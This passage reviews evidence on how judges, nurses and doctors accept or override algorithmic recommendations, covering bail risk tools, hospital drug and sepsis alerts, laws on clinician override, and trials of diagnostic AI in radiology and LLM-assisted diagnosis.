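Most bail tools give judges a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to know which one judges respond to. Kentucky introduced the prediction first. Before June 2011, its judges could see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, but the tool did not recommend a decision. That month, under a new policy, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

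Megan Stevenson was the first to analyse the Kentucky reform, in 2018, and measured the effect of the whole package. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

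Part of this rise might have been due to the score, because the reform also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some might have ignored before. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

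She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could see without a score that these people were low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed the state's advice can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for the lighter sentences that followed Virginia's score for sex offenders. Albright's results are consistent with judges avoiding blame but don't prove it. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of how much risk the state would accept, or treated it as the default.

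Under any of these explanations, a recommendation can change what judges do without telling them anything new about the defendant. Something similar may have happened in the mid-Atlantic city, where the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to jail. A judge who is free to reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. In Kentucky, recommendations made judges more lenient, but a recommendation to jail people could presumably give a judge the same protection for being harsh.

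### The randomised trial in Dane County

Neither of these studies shows whether judges make more accurate decisions with a tool than without one. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test this. Court staff used the defendant's age and criminal history to calculate a set of scores, called the Public Safety Assessment, for every case (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The recommendation was either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

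In the first 1,891 cases, the judge was almost equally lenient overall with and without the printout, granting a signature bond in 705 of 948 cases with it and 705 of 943 without it. The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, so the tool seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

Random assignment also made it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the tool, despite the selective labels problem. The two sets of cases should include about the same share of people who would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that share. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the tool, the judge requires cash bail from 250 people, and 130 of the other 750 commit misconduct. In 1,000 cases with the tool, the judge requires it from 256, and 125 of the other 744 commit misconduct. If the share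 is the same in both sets, the judge using the tool required cash bail from five more people who would have committed misconduct and one more who would not have, which makes four fewer errors overall.

In the trial of the tool, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also found no clear sign that the judge overrode the tool in the right cases.

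Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the tool's bail recommendations would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because many people who didn't need cash bail would have had to post it. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%.

This result is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed and compared how well the judge and the algorithm chose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County recommendations as they were, including the cutoff for cash bail. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail or jail for too many of them. Only about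 5% of defendants in the trial were arrested for a violent crime, so if the aim is to prevent violence, a tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of defendants is bound to be wrong about most of that 36%.

If recommendations are too harsh, a county can change the cutoff without needing judges to override them individually. Imai and colleagues also thought that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county gives great weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates. The mid-Atlantic city's cutoff may be too harsh as well. Its figures imply that about 29% of the people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, twice the rate among other released defendants. Following the advice would therefore have meant jailing about ten people to stop three from committing misconduct, and whether that is right is a value judgment that can't be settled by ranking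 defendants.

The Dane County results are interim and come from one county and one tool. The same judge also heard cases both with and without the tool, and a judge who sees its reasoning in every other case may start to apply that reasoning in the rest, which would hide some of the tool's effect. The estimated effect also depends on how judges respond to the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from the trial to simulate how the estimate might change with judges who respond differently.

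### What closer adherence might achieve

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

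Anwar and colleagues conclude that courts could release more people without making the public less safe if the judges who rarely follow release recommendations followed them more often. This supports following a tool when it recommends release. It doesn't show that judges should also follow recommendations to jail people, and the Dane County trial gives some reason to doubt that they should.

The Dane County results fit Dyevre's review, which concludes that risk tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. He cites an earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies that found fewer people were locked up and fewer reoffended after courts introduced risk tools, but over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre also sees no evidence that judges rely too much on algorithms, since they override them so often.

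Both conclusions need some qualification. The review does not discuss Kentucky, where a recommendation had quite a large effect on decisions. The average effect can also be small even when recommendations change who goes free, as may have happened in Dane County. As the first section explained, people can override a tool often and still rely on it too much.

If one judge in ten can improve on the algorithm, a court would ideally restrict overrides by the other nine, but it would have difficulty telling which judges those are. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the individual judges who did better, even with more than three years of data. They suggest training judges to focus on relevant information and giving them regular feedback about the defendants they released. They also suggest adding to the algorithm the facts that the stronger judges used, which would give judges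 less reason to override it.

A court could also restrict certain overrides without ranking its judges. It might start with overrides that jail people the tool recommends releasing, since the RAND results suggest that many of these do not improve public safety. Written reasons would help, as with Virginia's sentences, and the court could reject poor ones, such as the lack of a telephone.

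## Hospital alerts that clinicians dismiss

Doctors who prescribe drugs by computer often dismiss more than 90% of the warnings they get, whereas judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of the bail algorithm's recommendations. Many of the drug warnings are false alarms, so a high override rate can reflect good judgment, but a few of the dismissed warnings matter a great deal. Nurses, by contrast, may need a doctor's permission to act on their own view when they disagree with a software warning that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

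### How drug alerts work

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. It may warn the doctor that the patient is allergic to the drug, that it interacts badly with something else he takes, or that the dose is too high for his kidneys. She can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software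 produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts at the two hospitals.

Clinicians often know something the alert rules don't take into account. According to Poly and colleagues, their most common reasons for overriding an alert are that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Sometimes the record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have. Faulty design also causes false alarms. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert triggered by any diagnosis of depression on a patient's problem list, rather than by the reason for admission.

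*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient hadn't. That distinction is sensible, although a patient who was fine after a week of painkillers may not be fine after six months.

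Clinicians sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again.

### Which dismissals were right

Researchers judge whether an override was justified by comparing the clinician's reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. The table's ranges for single alert types come from Poly and colleagues' study-by-study list, and some differ from the ranges in their summary.

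| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Doctors seem to be mostly right when they dismiss allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. The figures for drug-interaction alerts are hard to interpret. Three studies in intensive care units found that 0%, 82% and 84% of overrides were appropriate. Doctors in similar units are unlikely to differ that much, so the researchers probably applied different standards.

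*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians still overrode 60%. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for actual harm reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

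### How the important alerts get lost

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 interaction alerts in a month, and 50 of them warn of a real danger. A doctor who knows nothing else about an alert should assume it is false, and will be right 95% of the time. If the hospital's doctors override 920 of the 950 false alerts and 30 of the 50 true ones, their override rate is 95%. An auditor would judge 97% of those overrides appropriate, even though the doctors overrode 60% of the alerts that warned of a real danger.

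These overrides raise accuracy from 5% to 94% by the first section's formula, but that formula gives a needless warning the same weight as a dangerous prescription.

If the doctors investigated every alert, at one minute each, it would take them nearly 17 hours, or 20 minutes for each real danger. That is time well spent if the danger is a fatal heart rhythm, but perhaps not if it is an upset stomach. It would also leave them less time for other patients.

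After many false alarms, clinicians begin to dismiss alerts out of habit, including the true ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains. This is called *alert fatigue*. Fierce Healthcare reported on a two-year-old boy who was allergic to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When a new allergy alert appeared, they overlooked it among the others and kept giving him an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened, partly because of the confusion, and he later died.

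However, the share of alerts that are false may matter more than the number of alerts. Override rates have also been high at a hospital where doctors saw an average of only 1.3 interaction alerts a day.

A hospital can make its most serious alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that divided its alerts into three levels. Overall, two-thirds of flagged prescriptions went ahead, but mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54% and reminders 1%. Doctors may have had little choice about the mandatory alerts, so the 97% doesn't show that they agreed with them. A wrong mandatory alert may delay a drug the patient needs.

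### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Sepsis alerts rely on a prediction rather than a simple rule about a drug. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers began publishing disappointing results in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed an alert was therefore usually right, but because the model missed about two-thirds of cases, nurses could not safely rule out sepsis when there was no alert.

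In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
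|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better but still raises about three to seven false alarms for every patient it correctly flags. Staff also get repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

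The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't give them a reliable score. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. With them included, the model caught only about 42% of sepsis cases there.

Nurses might still be right to check every alert. In the cases it caught, the model typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Avoiding 30 false alarms is therefore not worth missing the one true alert. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives. They also counted sepsis only if doctors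 had ordered tests and antibiotics, which an alert might have prompted, so the accuracy figures could be somewhat too high.

### Whether evaluating every alert saves lives

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, said that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimated that half the alerts were false, and said they drew nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. According to 404 Media, Kaiser has claimed that its Advance Alert system, which analyses patients' data hourly, saves an estimated 500 lives a year.

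Wong and colleagues describe another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), as generally more accurate than Epic's new model. They cite a 2022 study of why clinicians adopted TREWS and how it affected the timing of treatment.

An observational study might find that patients survive more often when a clinician evaluates their sepsis alert promptly. The prompt review might have saved them, but nurses also respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other ways. Doctors may also quickly confirm an obvious case of sepsis and hesitate over a patient with several illnesses, who is more likely to die whatever they do. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for how ill the patient looked to the nurse.

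Randomisation avoids this problem. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients that tested a warning system called CONCERN. The system predicts deterioration partly from patterns in nurses' notes, and gives each patient a green, yellow or red score every hour. It reduced the risk of death by 35.6%. This is much stronger evidence that a warning system can help, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of making someone evaluate each warning. To measure that, a hospital would have to show the same alerts on all its wards and randomly choose which wards must respond to each one.

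### Nurses who disagree with an alert

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, but he refused. According to Scientific American, a doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* says the woman received a slow infusion of fluids.

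The alert may have been right, since she could well have had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that called for a standard treatment in response to a prediction. Hart had the information and was willing to use it, but he needed a doctor to settle the matter. If no doctor had been nearby, he would have had to choose between disobeying an instruction and giving a treatment he thought might kill her.

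Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an exception, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor at the same hospital might dismiss dozens of drug alerts in a day without asking anyone.

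A nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert may delay treatment for hours. Requiring a doctor's approval could prevent that, but only if a doctor can respond quickly. Nurses should need approval to skip the protocol altogether, but not to pause a treatment that looks dangerous.

Nurses also need to know what set off an alert. UC Davis tried a chest sensor called BioButton, which warned nurses of changes in vital signs without giving specifics. Beebe often followed up its alerts and found nothing. She says nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

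### Laws on overriding clinical AI

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill on clinical judgment and vetoed another that would have protected staff who override AI. The California Nurses Association had sponsored both. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that hospitals, insurers and technology companies had opposed them, partly because they thought the first bill defined AI too broadly.

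The new law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the duty as ensuring that the provider actually exercises that judgment. The difference matters because a doctor who dismisses or accepts every alert unread still has the ability to judge. A hospital that requires nurses to get a doctor's approval could also argue that it complies, since the doctor is a licensed provider too.

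The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have required employers to tell staff that they may override AI when their professional judgment calls for it. It would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on an override, according to a California Legislature analysis. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that health workers get blamed if they follow a faulty machine and risk retaliation if they override it. An opponent read the bill as protecting clinicians whose overrides harm patients, but Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care.

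Newsom objected that the "solely" test was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes. The first objection has some merit. If a hospital had disciplined Hart, it could have said it was punishing him for disobeying the charge nurse, not for overriding the alert. But that is a reason to write a better test, and a panel of clinicians could have advised the commissioner.

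The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would also have prevented a company that developed or deployed a tool from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was the real cause of the harm. This rule would have directly addressed what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. According to Manatt Health's mid-year review, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), many states had considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had yet passed one that year.

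Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. It would ban retaliation against clinicians who override AI in line with the bill's rules, require training, and let them sue, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill went to the Senate's health committee, and no source reports that it has advanced since. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB4804* (2026), would give nurses access to the data and main factors behind a recommendation, and train them on how the system is known to fail. These measures could have helped Beebe work out whether the software had considered her patient's leukaemia, though she would still have needed time to look.

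## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is easier to study than bail recommendations or sepsis alerts, where it is hard to find out which overrides were right. Researchers can give doctors old cases with known answers and mix wrong advice with right advice. They can then count how many of the AI's errors the doctors correct (*c* in the first section's formula) and how many right suggestions they reject (*h*). But doctors may behave differently when no patient depends on their answers.

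### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

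| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were correct for 70% of the 40 scans. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. They corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions but, like the less experienced radiologists, gave a wrong rating to almost a fifth of the scans that came with a correct suggestion. If they had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would have got only about 79% of ratings right. Some of these mistakes might not matter to a patient, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same follow-up.

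The radiologists had a suggestion for every scan, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

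Experience seems to help doctors resist false AI marks, though nobody knows how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, some of which had a false AI mark. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readings, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

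A missing mark can mislead doctors as well. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the software and 39% with it. This is the error of omission that Parasuraman and Manzey described, because readers using the software missed some cancers they would have found on their own. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the net effect in a real clinic could still be good if the software helped readers find more cancers than it led them to miss.

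### Language models with planted errors

A language model gives the doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that tested whether trained doctors would notice errors in that prose. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

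Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the averages for the flawed-advice group include some physicians who never saw the errors.

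The averages also include the three cases without errors. If physicians in the flawed group did as well on those three as the other group, they got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed cases. That is much worse than 90.5%, but far better than they would have done by blindly following the advice.

Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that the course did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we also can't tell whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

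Warnings did help in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three other language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who got the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points.

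The gain is encouraging, but it is unclear whether the physicians or the models caught the errors. A physician who sees a red light may look at the case again and find the mistake, or may simply defer to three models instead of one. If physicians defer, the warnings will fail whenever the other models make the same mistake as the first. The planted errors were probably easier for the other models to spot than a model's natural errors, which they might well share. The researchers also tested both warnings together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

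### When radiologists give AI too little weight

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues reported an experiment in which professional radiologists read cases with and without accurate AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared its own results with Agarwal's data and found evidence in both sets of *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's evidence less weight than it deserves.

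To measure neglect, researchers need doctors to give probabilities rather than a yes or no. Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a finding that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, she should multiply the odds by six. They become 6 to 4, or 60%. The general form is:

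log-odds after = log-odds before + *w* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Here the strength is six, and *w* is the weight she gives it. If she follows Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. If she raises her estimate only to 38%, *w* is about 0.5, so she has given the evidence half its proper weight. Researchers can work out the typical weight from enough such estimates.

This example assumes the AI's evidence is independent of hers. If both of them reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's finding adds less evidence than it seems to, and her estimate should be below 60%. So even a radiologist who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can't combine the two opinions properly unless she also knows how much the evidence behind them overlaps.

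Neglect alone would only reduce the benefit of good advice. If the average benefit was zero, the predictions must have made some readings worse, perhaps because radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when that prediction was uncertain. This also helps to reconcile Agarwal's result with Dratsch's, because people can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases.

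Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour assigning each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than showing the radiologist a prediction every time. Suppose the AI is confident about half of all X-rays and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the rest, while a radiologist gets 85% of both kinds right. If the AI takes the first half and the radiologist the second, they get 90% right overall. A radiologist who saw the AI's prediction for every X-ray would have to combine it with her own reading quite well to beat that, and the experiment suggests that most radiologists don't.

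A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis would forbid this arrangement, because no doctor would review the AI's half of the cases. Sánchez describes a trial of something similar, in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. But a hospital that divides its cases this way has to know that the AI's confidence is justified for that hospital's patients, and no radiologist will be checking the AI's cases if the software begins to fail on them.

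Radiologists may also use AI differently once they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

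The fall could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they began checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show a modest rise in errors that radiologists should have overridden but didn't.

### Trials in which the model did better alone

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial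 tested neither explanation.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later trials have found more benefit from giving doctors a model, even when that model was GPT-4. One trial, which *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions, gave physicians information about the patient in stages and found a modest improvement. Sánchez calls Goh's trial the only randomised one of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. That seems too narrow, since radiologists in a larger experiment also had to come up with their own diagnoses.

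*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, while the others saw GPT-4's answers in different formats, with its own mistakes left in.

| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists who followed a wrong one | Gain over no AI |
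|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (may be chance) |
| Ranked list of five (figures for the first) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (may be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Ranked lists misled radiologists the most, although doctors are used to thinking in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

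They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. It did help compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The step-by-step group did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format and partly because the radiologists accepted more of its right answers. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format, but another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a separate study, found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its misleading answers.

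GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. The radiologists given step-by-step AI answers were clearly more accurate than those with no AI, but when they overrode the AI, they changed more right diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong ones to right.

### The Swedish screening trial

Doctors and AI have worked together most successfully in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by AI.

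According to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. So the trial compared two ways of organising a screening programme, and radiologists read the scans in both.

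The final results came out in January 2026. The most important concerned *interval cancers*, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sánchez gives the figures from the trial's different analyses:

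| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by 44%. The difference in interval cancers, those found between screenings, may be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI raised their rate by more than 18%. This is good evidence against the worst fears about automation bias. If radiologists had relaxed whenever the software rated a scan as low-risk, and missed many cancers they would otherwise have found, more interval cancers should have appeared.

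Large programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains, though without randomly assigning women. With AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. Neither MASAI nor these figures show how many lives AI saves, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and the three MASAI analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

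The Swedish system worked well as a whole, but that doesn't show that the radiologists' overrides improved it. For example, the software alone might have found 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists another 0.4 that it had missed. Or the software might have found 7.0, and radiologists wrongly dismissed 0.6 of them. In both cases, the programme finds 6.4 and beats the old system. To tell which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to compare the software's result for each scan with the radiologist's decision and with what happened to the woman later.

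*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on about 116,000 past NHS mammograms. The software alone found 54.1% of the cancers, including ones diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader had found 43.7%. But it also flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with the reader's 4.8%. On these figures, the radiologist's main contribution might be to clear false alarms rather than to find cancers the software missed. False alarms mean more tests and frightening days or weeks for the women, so clearing them would be worthwhile even if it meant missing an occasional cancer. The software, patients and follow-up all differed from MASAI's, so we can't assume the rates would hold in Sweden.

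The Swedish programme improved while using less human review. It dropped the second radiologist for most women and kept two for those at highest risk, a cautious version of the sorting that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. A law requiring two human readings of every mammogram would have prevented this change.

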